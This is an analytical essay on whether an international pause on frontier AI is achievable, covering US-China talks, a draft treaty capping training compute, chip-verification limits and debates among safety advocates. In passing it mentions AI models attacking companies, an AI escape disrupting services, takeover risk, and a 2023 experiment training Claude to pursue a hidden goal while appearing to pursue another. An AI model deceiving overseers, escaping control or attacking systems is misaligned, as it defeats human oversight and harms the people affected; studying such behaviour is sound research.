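American and Chinese officials met in Switzerland in 2024 to discuss the dangers of AI. The Chinese side treated runaway AI as an academic worry and turned the conversation to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said Beijing naturally sees any American proposal to restrict a capability as "a trap". That November, the two governments nevertheless agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command and control.

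The same suspicion returned in September 2026. In his first essay on pacing, Amodei sought China's cooperation but also wanted to keep American restrictions on selling it advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. China's foreign ministry replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. *Global Times*, a state-run newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

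Chinese officials have also warned about AI. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote that AI in the hands of hostile forces could threaten China's political and ideological security and its critical infrastructure. He called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*). Xi told Trump on 19 November that the two countries should ensure AI "always remains under human control" (Global Times, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*).

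These statements are more consistent than they look. Beijing objects to limits that would keep it behind, and it fears what foreign powers might do with AI. It would therefore have little reason to accept Amodei's plan, in which both countries slow down and the United States keeps its lead. It might have good reason to accept a halt that bound the United States equally, because that would remove a threat and China would give up less than the United States would. But Xi has not proposed such a halt, and "human control" is vague enough to fit almost any policy. Chen seems more worried about who controls AI than about humans losing control of it.

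### What the two governments have agreed

In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start an official dialogue on AI. Mythos, a model Anthropic had withheld because of its hacking abilities, had alarmed both governments. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said at the time that one aim of the dialogue was to keep such models away from "non-state actors", according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

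At their September summit the two leaders agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The White House announcement gave no opening date and left unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would disclose (InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), in Greek). Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then need to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. He suggested that an AI agent breaking into computers in either country might qualify.

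By November, Bessent also expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The Chinese state news agency's account, as given in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), is more general, mentioning only security risks and human control. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the meeting produced no major breakthrough. China was threatening countermeasures against the new chip rule that week.

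The two governments have not announced any limits on what either country may train. McGuire thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the two countries can agree on at present. The dialogue could still help with a later pause, since a government that makes companies report incidents learns more about what they are doing, and technical staff who deal with each other regularly could help design inspections. But it is little evidence of whether China would accept a halt, because the Trump administration opposes slowing down and has not offered China one.

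### A draft agreement

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have written out what such an offer might contain. The institute is a nonprofit whose leaders believe that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Like the earlier proposal *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), the institute's draft draws on the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons, but in much more detail.

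The United States and China would lead a coalition, each with a veto over its decisions. Members would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ computing operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site and could use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. Further training of existing models would be limited to 10²³ operations.

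The ban would prohibit many things companies do now. DeepSeek-V3, released in 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so neither country could train another model on that scale. People could keep using existing models, and the coalition could make exceptions for areas such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

Members would have 120 days to declare every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and to put them in monitored facilities. They would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data center, and any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

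Scher and colleagues chose 16 chips because a group that small would take too long to break the main limit. Running at half their theoretical speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. They would need about a week to reach 10²² operations but two years to reach 10²⁴.

The agreement would also restrict research, because better methods can make up for having less computing power. Members would stop work on better AI chips and on making general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train. Applied research, such as drug discovery, could continue.

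Enforcement would begin with diplomacy and economic sanctions. If those failed, members could use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" a project to build superintelligence, even one in a country that had never joined. The halt could last for decades, until researchers had a record of solving the problem of controlling advanced AI.

Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their proposed agreement doesn't exist, and they suggest building up to it in stages. They also concede that the agreement would end the American technological lead. The terms are therefore better for China than for the United States, which counts against the view that China would be the one to refuse.

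### What inspectors could check

Verification would begin with finding existing chips. Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, report that Epoch AI used public information to trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. It located the buildings housing only 15 percent of the chips, but it searched only for very large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for.

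Satellites can find large data centers by their cooling equipment. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data center above 10 megawatts, roughly the power used by 10,000 H100s, and missed all four below that size. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's findings on visibility with the time each cluster would need to perform a given number of operations. The times are scaled up from Scher and colleagues' assumptions for 16 chips.

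| H100-equivalents | How visible, if nobody hides it | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Fits in a 12-meter container | 4 months | 32 years |
| 1,000 | Cooling resembles a hospital's or hotel's | 12 days | 3 years |
| 10,000 | Satellites usually find it | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 100,000 | Very hard to miss | 3 hours | 12 days |

To enforce the proposed limit, inspectors would have to find small clusters, because 1,000 chips could break it in under two weeks and satellites would probably miss a cluster of that size. A higher limit would be much easier to check. Two of the other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would set it at 10²⁷ operations, which 10,000 chips would take about three years to reach. But that is too high to stop present development, since most of Anthropic's 2026 models would have stayed under it.

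Concealment makes this harder. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the larger ones would be difficult to hide. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines one possible hiding place and notes that nobody yet knows whether a state could train a frontier model underwater. Intelligence agencies may find more than researchers using public sources. A state that hid a cluster would also have to keep its staff quiet, which rewards and protection for whistleblowers could make harder.

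New chips are much easier to track. Only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and TSMC dominates both processor manufacturing and chip packaging. Inspectors at a few dozen sites could follow nearly all production, and Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier chips is infeasible today. China's growing domestic industry is the main complication, because Chinese officials would have to let foreign inspectors into factories they consider strategic.

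Monitoring chips in declared data centers would at first require people on site, cameras, and measurements of power use and network traffic. Inspectors could repeat part of a declared job to see whether it gave the reported result. They could also limit the connections between chips, since training a model needs much faster connections than running a finished one. If they still weren't sure, they could switch the chips off. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take another two to five years to develop mechanisms in the chips that allow remote monitoring and that a government couldn't defeat.

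The harder problem is that a halt to training wouldn't stop existing models from doing AI research, and inspectors would find it much more difficult to tell that research apart from ordinary use. In 2025 Scher and colleagues thought models weren't obviously good enough at research for this to matter. METR's estimate that AI assistance accounts for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic suggests it matters now. Governments also can't recall models whose weights developers have published.

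Limits on research by people are the hardest part of the draft to verify. Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence, which they think is manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) also explores verification methods, but warns that publishing them could help people evade the limits.

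The limits on computing power depend on the research ban, which is the weak part. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train now would take only 10²² in a little over four years, and someone could train it in a week on 16 chips without anyone's permission. A partly effective ban would slow this fall, but inspectors would have to look for smaller clusters each year.

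Satellites, chip records and inspectors would probably give each country a fair idea of whether the other was complying with a pause of a year or two on the largest training runs. A decades-long halt on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would need technology and access that nobody has yet. Even good verification would only reveal a violation, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the other members should respond to one. They also leave open whether China and the United States could check each other's policing.

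### The price of enforcement

The institute's draft would give governments powers that many people would find oppressive. Members could not fund, publish or teach prohibited research, which would restrict some university courses as well as companies. Officials would track researchers and question them about their work. An American company wanting to train a medium-sized model would have to show inspectors its code and data and get a Chinese official's approval.

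Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse these powers. They reply that the danger is worse without an agreement, because a company that built a superintelligence it could control might leave between one and ten people in charge of the most powerful technology ever made. They suggest narrow legal powers, shared international control and openness as safeguards. The reply is strong if superintelligence is near, but someone who thinks it is decades away would object that people would live under surveillance for years to prevent something that wasn't about to happen.

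The loss of liberty could also grow with time. If training came to need little enough computing power, people could train dangerous AI on ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues say that monitoring those computers would not be morally desirable even if it worked. Their proposal restricts research partly to avoid needing such monitoring. If the research ban failed, governments would have to choose between monitoring everyone's computers and giving up the halt.

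Enforcement could also start a war. A footnote in the draft describes a superintelligence built outside the agreement as comparable in danger to "a mass thermonuclear exchange". A government that believed this might attack a data center in another country on uncertain evidence. Arbel and Tokson fear that an AI race could lead to preemptive strikes, and an agreement enforced by sabotage would carry some of the same risk.

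### Countries other than China

The two-power structure may be an obstacle. China says it wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, and it presents itself as a partner of developing countries. Under the institute's draft, those countries would accept limits set by the United States and China and have no veto. In return, they would keep access to monitored chips, which countries outside the agreement could not buy.

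Some countries would have to cooperate from the start because of what they make. The agreement couldn't track new chips without access to factories in Taiwan, whose status China and the United States dispute. Taiwan already accepts international nuclear inspections without being a party to the nuclear treaty, and Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

They expect that if China and the United States stopped, the next country would need a couple of years to catch up, leaving time to persuade or pressure it. That may be too optimistic. Bellamy estimates that his institute in the Emirates would need only six months, although he has an interest in making it sound competitive. The coalition could stop selling new chips to the Emirates, but the institute could keep training with the ones already there.

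## Whether believing a pause impossible helps to make it so

There is good reason to doubt that a pause will happen soon, because the president would veto it, a company might not join and the Chinese government suspects a trap. But this doubt can itself make a pause less likely. People who fear AI conclude that nobody will stop it, so they stop asking for a pause. Lawmakers and colleagues then hear few requests for one and assume that few people want it. This seems to confirm that a pause is impossible, and people who fear AI are left hoping that the best developer wins.

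If all of this happens, fatalism is partly self-fulfilling, and fatalists will see little evidence that they are wrong. But the argument works only if all three of its assumptions are true: advocates are hiding or softening what they want, lawmakers take their cue from advocates, and asking openly does more good than harm.

The researcher Katja Grace has made a version of this argument for years. Matuschak's *Let's think about slowing down AI*, a set of notes on Grace's earlier essay of the same name, reports her central point that people in AI have absorbed the idea that slowing down is impossible and not worth trying, without having thought about it enough to be so sure. Grace also noticed that people who talk of creating something like a god become very modest in their ambitions when the subject turns to slowing the research.

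*Live disagreements with people around me* (Grace, November 2026) lists points on which Grace differs from people she knows. Three concern whether a halt would be good or safe to ask for, not whether it is possible. She thinks it is far more important to stop dangerous AI soon than to avoid stopping too much, while the people around her worry about over-regulation. She thinks a halt is unlikely to last for an extremely long time, because people would not forget such a valuable technology. And she doesn't think it very dangerous to involve the public, whom some of her acquaintances treat as a powerful, unpredictable force that should be left alone.

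Fatalism is therefore only one reason for keeping quiet about a pause. Someone who fears a clumsy law or an angry public would stay quiet even after learning that a pause was possible.

### The dispute among advocates

The disagreement became public the same month. *AISN #85*, an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), describes a debate over whether to convince developers to stop advancing AI or to keep the developers considered most responsible in the lead. Much of the debate concerned "Against SURA", an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander. SURA stands for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". Alexander uses it for the view that careful companies, their employees and careful countries must all stop regardless of what others do, with no plan for what happens if the race continues.

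In a reply titled *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, the blogger Zvi sets out Alexander's reasoning. Plan A is a global pause, and Plan C covers everything people would do without one. Alexander prefers Plan A but thinks it probably won't happen, so much of the hope for a good outcome lies in Plan C. Plan C needs companies whose leaders and staff take the danger seriously. Alexander argues that telling those companies to stop and those employees to quit would sacrifice the more likely plan for a better chance at the less likely one.

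Alexander is not a fatalist. In a passage that Pace (2026) quotes in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, he says his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments and his second is a pause that the most careful companies work out among themselves. But his advice depends on how unlikely he thinks Plan A is, and a slightly more pessimistic reader could drop Plan A entirely. Vitalik (2026), the co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* that Plan C works much like openly nationalist plans to win the race in practice, since both amount to good people accelerating before bad people catch up.

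One reader of a detailed plan for a pause commented that they would have welcomed one but thought it would take a political miracle to get it within two years, so they wanted a company like Anthropic to win. A single comment can't show how common this reasoning is. The reader also feared that a long pause would give many more companies the means to build something dangerous, and that the world would be worse off if the pause then broke down. Better evidence that a pause was possible might therefore not have changed the reader's mind.

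### Whether advocates hide what they want

The most direct evidence of hidden views is a 2023 Effective Altruism Forum post by Leahy and Gabe, of the AI company Conjecture. They reported talking about pauses with many people in AI safety, investment and politics, and wrote that too many followed the same line of thought. These people thought that stopping progress toward artificial general intelligence would be great but was infeasible, so they would ask for something feasible instead. They believed that asking for more would make others take them less seriously, so they would be tactical about what they said while avoiding outright lies.

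Leahy and Gabe called this lying, and said it did practical harm. People had repeatedly told them that most of the AI safety community didn't want a halt, but the two believed many of these supposed opponents privately agreed with them. They also complained that Dario Amodei had used a moderate proposal, the responsible scaling policy, to present a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position. Under such a policy, a company promises to pause if its models become dangerous before it has adequate safeguards.

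Their evidence is hard to weigh because it comes from private conversations that they didn't count, and they had a campaign to promote. Readers raised two good objections beneath the post. One pointed out that a person who wants a $20 minimum wage can honestly campaign for $15 if that has a better chance, provided they don't hide their preference for $20. Another suggested that many people who never called for a halt simply didn't want one. Someone who says nothing publicly about a pause may privately support or doubt it, so an observer can learn very little from silence alone.

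A commenter also gave a public example, from a U.S. Senate hearing in May 2023. Senator Richard Blumenthal asked Sam Altman about his earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal brought up jobs, and Altman responded to that. The scientist Gary Marcus, another witness, then told the senators that Altman had not said what his worst fear was. Altman replied that he feared causing significant harm to the world, but didn't mention extinction. The senators may have come away thinking his fears were milder than his earlier statement suggested.

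Holden Karnofsky, then of the funder Open Philanthropy, did what Leahy and Gabe asked and stated his preference. In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky (2023) wrote that if it were up to him the world would pause, but that he didn't know whether to prioritize campaigning for any particular policy. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. He also saw a risk that people would mistake his lack of active campaigning for opposition to measures he supported, which is the mechanism the fatalism argument depends on.

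Much of this reticence had gone by late 2026. Employees of frontier companies had signed a public letter on pacing, and the companies' heads were openly arguing about it. Some insiders still seem to want more than they ask for. Zvi's *Being Against Handoverism* quotes the writer Ruxandra Teslo, who found a "feeling of inevitability and helplessness" among the people who create AI. She told a reporter that some of them want an outside force to stop them because they feel they can't stop on their own. Teslo doesn't say how many feel this way, but if a senator asked them whether they would support a law, their answer might differ from anything their employers have said.

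### Whether people misjudge one another

Silence does more harm if people also mistake it for disagreement. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most members of a group privately hold a view but believe that most of the others don't. 80,000 Hours' *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, a guide to what ordinary people can do, relies on a similar idea. It asks worried readers to tell friends and colleagues what they think, because many worried people say nothing, and people learn from those they trust which opinions are reasonable.

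That is a plausible account of how opinion spreads, but the guide has no measurements of how far people misjudge each other's views on AI. Advocates disagree about what their own circle believes. Alexander thinks there is now a consensus for SURA among rationalists and effective altruists, two overlapping communities that have long worried about AI. Zvi, who also knows these communities well, says there is no such consensus and that only a minority holds even a weak version of the view. At least one of them is wrong about the people around him. But if Alexander is wrong, he is overestimating support for stopping, while the fatalism argument depends on people underestimating it.

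One person speaking up can attract attention, as Jacob Coxon did by resigning from Anthropic. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, thought the company heads then drew even more attention by calling for a slowdown. But polls on the pace of AI showed no matching jump, so nobody can tell whether people had been waiting for permission to voice an opinion or were only following a dramatic story.

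The claim that advocates' silence keeps lawmakers from acting is weaker. Members of Congress have polls, donors and angry constituents, so they would know that most Americans want slower AI even if no safety researcher said so. Politicians moved against data centers because residents organized, while most specialists were discussing something else. Lawmakers lack evidence that voters would punish them over frontier AI, and advocates' silence can have caused only part of that lack.

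Specialists matter more once a bill exists. A member of Congress who is unsure about the Sanders–Casar ban will probably ask groups that work on AI risk, and will learn that the Alliance for Secure AI didn't endorse it. The Alliance had its own reasons, but any group that withholds its endorsement only because it expects the bill to fail gives undecided members a reason to vote against it.

### Whether asking for more helps

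Supporters of open demands often appeal to the radical flank effect, in which a group with extreme demands makes moderate groups look reasonable, so the moderates win more. The effect can also be negative, when opponents use the radicals to discredit everyone on their side. Commenters on Leahy and Gabe's post raised the positive effect, and one of them, who worked in animal advocacy, urged people to look at what had worked for past movements before deciding that bold demands were the only honest strategy.

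Pause campaigners' experience shows how the range of acceptable demands can change. In The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, Elmore recalls an older belief that politicians would think anyone who raised the danger was crazy, and that the person would lose all influence. She decided that this had changed and expected others to see asking for a pause as the obvious next step, but they were less keen than she had thought. She ended up founding PauseAI US herself. By 2026 a senator was proposing prison sentences for people who build superintelligence, and people could agree with him without being thought crazy.

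Campaigners don't deserve all the credit for the Sanders bill. AI systems became much more capable over the same years, and OpenAI's models attacked other companies. Those events might have produced the bill even if Elmore had not campaigned. Still, the history is evidence against the old fear that asking for a pause early would make politicians dismiss everyone worried about AI as a crank. Elmore and others did ask early, and politicians did not react that way.

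Credibility can also suffer when a prediction fails. After METR's November report on how far AI was speeding up research, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo made an intelligence explosion in 2027 his baseline, and the researcher Paul Christiano saw a material risk of AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. Zvi reports both judgements in *AI #194* and expects some people to declare the whole subject discredited if 2027 passes quietly. He thinks forecasters should then lose some credibility, but no more than an election forecaster who gave the losing candidate a real chance. Campaigners who warn of a serious risk in 2027 can keep much more of their credibility after a quiet year than those who say "we have a year left".

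People who ask for a pause can still accept smaller measures. In June 2026 advocates had to decide whether to accept a federal bill called GAAIA. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that the analyst Anton Leicht argued for accepting it because it would start building the federal machinery that any serious regulation needs. The alternative was to hope that a Democratic Congress would pass something better, which would take time. The Democrats won Congress five months later, but a stronger bill would still need Trump's signature, so waiting has not yet produced a stronger law.

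In *Can Republicans STOP AI Doom?*, Shapira doubts that incremental bills and protests against data centers will lead to strong action soon enough. His guests, the Republican organizers Brendan and Randan Steinhauser, answer that this work builds the coalition that would later regulate superintelligence. An advocate can follow their advice and still say openly that a halt would be better. This avoids the pretence that Leahy and Gabe complained of, and lets lawmakers know that the small bill won't settle the matter.

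### Technologies that people held back

Fatalists sometimes claim that nobody can stop a useful technology. History gives several counterexamples, and they resemble AI to very different degrees.

Human cloning looked close after scientists in Scotland announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep. Many countries banned cloning to produce a child, and in 2005 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a nonbinding declaration against human cloning. The United States never passed a federal ban. Nearly thirty years after the 1997 announcement, nobody has produced a confirmed human clone, although Chinese scientists announced in 2018 that they had cloned monkeys.

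As with AI, scientists in rival countries could have gone ahead with human cloning, and no world authority was ready to stop them. But a country gains no military advantage from a cloned baby, and a company could expect little profit and a great deal of disgust. Animal cloning also fails often, with terrible results for the animals. The ban can also survive a violation, since one secret clone would only cause a scandal. People who fear superintelligence think a single secret AI project could be fatal.

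Governments raced to build supersonic airliners for national prestige. The United States began its program in 1963 to compete with Britain and France, and the Soviet Union built a rival aircraft. Congress cut off the American program's funding in 1971, and regulators banned civilian supersonic flight over American land in 1973, largely because of the noise. Concorde carried passengers from 1976 until 2003, and no airline has offered supersonic flights since.

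In this case a leading country left a technological race while its rivals continued, although many Americans had warned that it would fall behind. The campaign against aircraft noise resembles the present campaign against data centers. But the economics were different. Concorde burned a lot of fuel to carry about a hundred people, and airlines wanted few of the planes. Protesters opposed a weak industry, while the AI companies are raising tens of billions of dollars.

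A closer match to a conditional pause comes from biology. In 1974 leading researchers asked colleagues around the world to hold off on certain experiments combining DNA from different organisms that might create dangerous microbes. In February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety precautions under which most of the work could resume. The researchers stopped voluntarily, before any known accident and without a treaty. But they were a fairly small group of academics who depended on public grants and had almost no industry behind them. A pause at OpenAI and Anthropic would disappoint investors as well as delay the companies' scientists.

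Biological weapons, unlike cloning, had military value. President Nixon ended the American offensive program in 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union, and a treaty banning such weapons followed in 1972. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran an enormous program for years, so a fatalist can fairly cite this case. But the United States did give up these weapons first, and most other countries have not pursued them.

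These cases show that restraint sometimes happens, but not how often it succeeds, because a search for technologies that people stopped leaves out those they tried and failed to stop. None of the four had AI's combination of commercial value, military value and little room for cheating.

In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) disagrees with Grace's claim that a halt would be unlikely to last for an extremely long time. wolajacy argues that AI's rapid progress depends on a surge of investment and that investors frighten easily, so a pause would probably bring an AI winter, a long slump in funding, after which progress would depend on the slow improvement of chips. wolajacy thinks never building superintelligence would be worse than running a moderate risk of extinction.

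DNA research restarted within a year, while supersonic passenger flight has not returned in more than twenty years. Demand is the most likely explanation, since biologists wanted to resume and airlines did not. AI companies already have paying customers, so AI looks more like the DNA case. wolajacy may be right that investors would take years to return in the same numbers. A slow restart would be partly an advantage for anyone who wants time to do safety work.

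### How a small chance can be worth pursuing

Suppose a pause really is unlikely. That still doesn't settle whether to campaign for one or to help a preferred developer. Let *q* be the chance of a pause and *m* the chance that the preferred developer leads if there is no pause. The total risk of catastrophe is

*q* × (risk with a pause) + (1 − *q*) × [*m* × (risk if the preferred lab leads) + (1 − *m*) × (risk if another lab leads)].

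Campaigning raises *q*, so the benefit is

(rise in the chance of a pause) × (risk removed by a pause).

Helping the preferred lab raises *m*, which matters only if no pause happens. The benefit is

(rise in the chance that the preferred lab leads) × (risk gap between labs) × (chance of no pause).

The numbers below are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them. They start from a 5 percent chance of a pause.

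| Use of the same effort | Calculation | Fall in total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign for a pause | 5 points × 15 points | 0.75 points |
| Help the lab, with a small effect | 5 points × 5 points × 0.95 | 0.24 points |
| Help the lab, with a large effect | 20 points × 10 points × 0.95 | 1.9 points |

In the first comparison, campaigning does about three times as much good, even though the campaign will fail nine times in ten. In the last row, helping the lab does more than twice as much good as campaigning. The difference comes from how much the effort changes the chance of each outcome and how much that outcome matters.

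The low chance of a pause barely affects the choice. It enters the calculation only through the 0.95 chance of no pause, which would rise to 0.99 if the chance of a pause were 1 percent instead of 5. A fatalist therefore has to defend the stronger claim that effort would barely raise the chance of a pause. If the campaign raised it by only 1 point, the benefit would be 0.15 points, less than either figure for helping the lab. Effort may help a lot if a pause is unlikely because few people have asked for one, but hardly at all if the obstacle is a particular president who will veto it, at least until he leaves office.

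The formulas also treat the two efforts as independent, and Alexander's main objection is that they aren't. Suppose the campaign raises the chance of a pause from 5 to 10 percent but persuades so many careful people to quit that the preferred lab becomes 10 points less likely to lead. If the labs differ in risk by 10 points, that loss adds about 0.9 points of risk, slightly more than the 0.75 the campaign removed. If they differ by 5 points, it adds only 0.45, and the campaign still reduces risk overall. The objection is therefore strongest for people who see a large difference between labs, and for campaigns that weaken the preferred lab.

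Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, describes a way for one company to pause that would weaken it less. The company would stop research on making models more capable, define the pause to suit its own teams, and move staff to safety work and products instead of dismissing them. It would resume training if its rivals didn't follow. Irving also argues that a promise to pause if others do isn't always easier to get than an actual pause. Keeping such a promise requires a company to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and why, which companies don't usually do. A company that stops for a while gives its rivals something clear to respond to.

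Under Irving's version, the company would still lose some of its lead while rivals decided. Zvi is uncertain about the overall effect but expects reasonable forms of stopping and speaking out to help even under Plan C. He accepts that taking Alexander's target to its extreme would hurt.

### Now or after a shock

Some people who favor a pause want to wait before demanding one. They reason that the public will tolerate only a few months of halted progress and that those months would be most useful when AI is more dangerous and can help with safety research. Karnofsky, whose 2023 post is sometimes grouped with this view, wanted the world to pause at once but worried about getting a bad version of a pause.

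A government might ban large training runs, for example, while companies kept building data centers and improving their methods. Once the ban ended or companies found a way around it, progress could be much faster than if nobody had paused. People might also decide that the campaigners had "cried wolf". Karnofsky thought a moratorium passed by Congress with broad public support would probably be good, even if enforcement was weak at first and other countries hadn't joined. He thought a pause by executive order would be bad if enforcement was patchy, hardware and methods kept improving, and the next administration was likely to cancel it. He held both opinions with low confidence.

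The distinction is still useful because campaigners who accept any measure called a pause could end up with something like Greg Abbott's short-lived halt on data centers in Texas. They would then have to explain why frontier AI had kept advancing.

Grace emphasizes stopping dangerous AI soon. One argument for starting early is that nobody can tell exactly when a model will become dangerous, and inspectors, laws and treaties take time to prepare. If people wait for clear proof of danger, AI will keep advancing while governments work out how to stop it. A first pause would also leave behind staff and rules that a second could use, and it would show doubters that a pause is possible.

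Trying a policy once doesn't always make it easier to repeat. Many people who accepted the first pandemic lockdown resented later ones. A halt to frontier training would disturb daily life far less, but if it brought no visible benefit and China caught up, voters might well refuse to repeat it.

Rob Wiblin gives the best reason to save some effort for later. He thinks another warning shot, an alarming incident short of catastrophe, could soon make people 10 or 100 times as willing to act. His examples range from another escape that disrupts services ordinary people use to an AI system that disables critical infrastructure, can't be fully shut down, or causes a pandemic. The days and weeks after such an incident could be the most important in AI policy.

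If a warning shot made the same work ten times as effective, it would be better to save the work until then whenever the chance of a timely warning shot was above 10 percent. But money can be saved for later in a way that volunteers' time can't. The shock may also never come, or may be the catastrophe itself. The Hugging Face attack was a warning shot that helped bring the subject to Congress, but Trump still opposes slowing down.

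Wiblin wants some people to press for better policy now, partly to gain experience and contacts, while others prepare bills. After a serious shock, he expects angry voters, legislators who know less about AI than those who work on it today, and less concern about inconveniencing the companies. He guesses that better-informed groups would rally around a simple slogan such as "ban superintelligence". Legislators may then pass whatever is ready. If nobody has worked out how a pause would start, whom it would bind and when it would end, they could pass one of the bad versions Karnofsky feared.

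### What the fatalist gets right

Some pessimism is accurate. Trump's term lasts until January 2029 whether or not AI researchers believe a pause is possible, and saying more clearly that they want one won't produce 67 votes in the Senate. People also have limited time. An engineer who knows how to make models safer may be a poor lobbyist, and might achieve far more with an hour in a laboratory than with an hour in Washington. That engineer could be right to leave the campaign to others even if the campaign as a whole is worthwhile.

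This reply is strongest when it is limited to a specific measure and date. "Congress won't enact a strong pause over Trump's objection in 2027" is a reasonable forecast, but we can infer much less from it about California, the next president or a halt that companies begin themselves. Broad political predictions about AI have already proved unreliable. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, recall that the industry's network looked likely to dominate the midterms when it launched in 2025. By October 2026 it had reported no new donations for a quarter, and they described it as being in dire straits. It then won most of its races, many of them in safe seats, so their confident account also needed correcting within weeks.

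80,000 Hours argues that the US government could easily stop a race to superintelligence if that were its top priority, because the race depends on few experts and few chip factories. The argument rests mostly on that condition, and voters don't rank AI anywhere near the top of their priorities. But argument and organizing can change priorities, unlike the laws of physics, and it is hard to know how much until someone tries.

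Karnofsky, who was unsure whether to campaign himself, thought at least someone should, partly to find out how feasible it is to mobilize the public. Limited time is a good reason for most safety researchers to keep doing research instead of campaigning, but it doesn't justify telling a lawmaker who asks that nobody serious wants a pause, since an honest answer takes only a few minutes.

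## The case for keeping the most careful developer ahead

Deciding not to campaign for a pause is not by itself a reason to help a particular company. The argument for helping one has its own premises, and its best-known defenders run Anthropic, the company it usually favors.

Supporters of this strategy argue that somebody will build very powerful AI soon, whatever any one company does, and that developers differ in how carefully they train, test and protect their models. They also argue that the leading company has more influence over safety than a follower, since it meets new dangers first, rivals copy its methods, researchers want to join it and lawmakers ask for its advice. They conclude that people who fear AI should help the most careful developer to lead.

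Only the claim that somebody will build it anyway bears on a pause, and it has a weak and a strong form. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the weak form when NPR asked why companies that fear AI don't simply slow down. He said that Anthropic had done so several times, without saying when or for how long, but that one company's restraint would not solve a "collective action problem" (KMUW, *Anthropic co-founder says slowing AI is a 'collective action problem'*, 2026). He may well be right, but the usual remedy for a collective action problem is a binding rule. The case for backing a developer instead of seeking a pause needs the strong form, which is that no law or treaty will stop all the developers in time, or that pursuing one is a poor use of effort.

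The claims about care and influence don't depend on whether a pause is possible. OpenAI and Anthropic might differ greatly in care even if Congress were about to halt them both. They might also be equally reckless even if a pause were impossible, in which case a fatalist would have no reason to prefer either. Influence could help bring about a pause, because a leading developer that lawmakers trust could ask them for one, though Amodei has chosen not to.

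The argument also assumes that outsiders can identify the most careful developer, that this developer will stay careful once it leads, and that outsiders' help affects who leads.

### How Anthropic makes the case

Anthropic's founders have long held that safety research needs advanced models. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* describes a 2023 experiment in which Evan Hubinger was building a version of Claude that pursued a secret goal while appearing to pursue a public one, to test whether standard training would remove the deception. He and Jared Kaplan recognized that training might remove clumsy deception and leave the sophisticated kind, so a result from a weak model would reveal little about a strong one. This is a good reason to give safety researchers access to frontier models, but they don't always need to work for the company that owns the models.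 The plan for embedded evaluators assumes that they don't.

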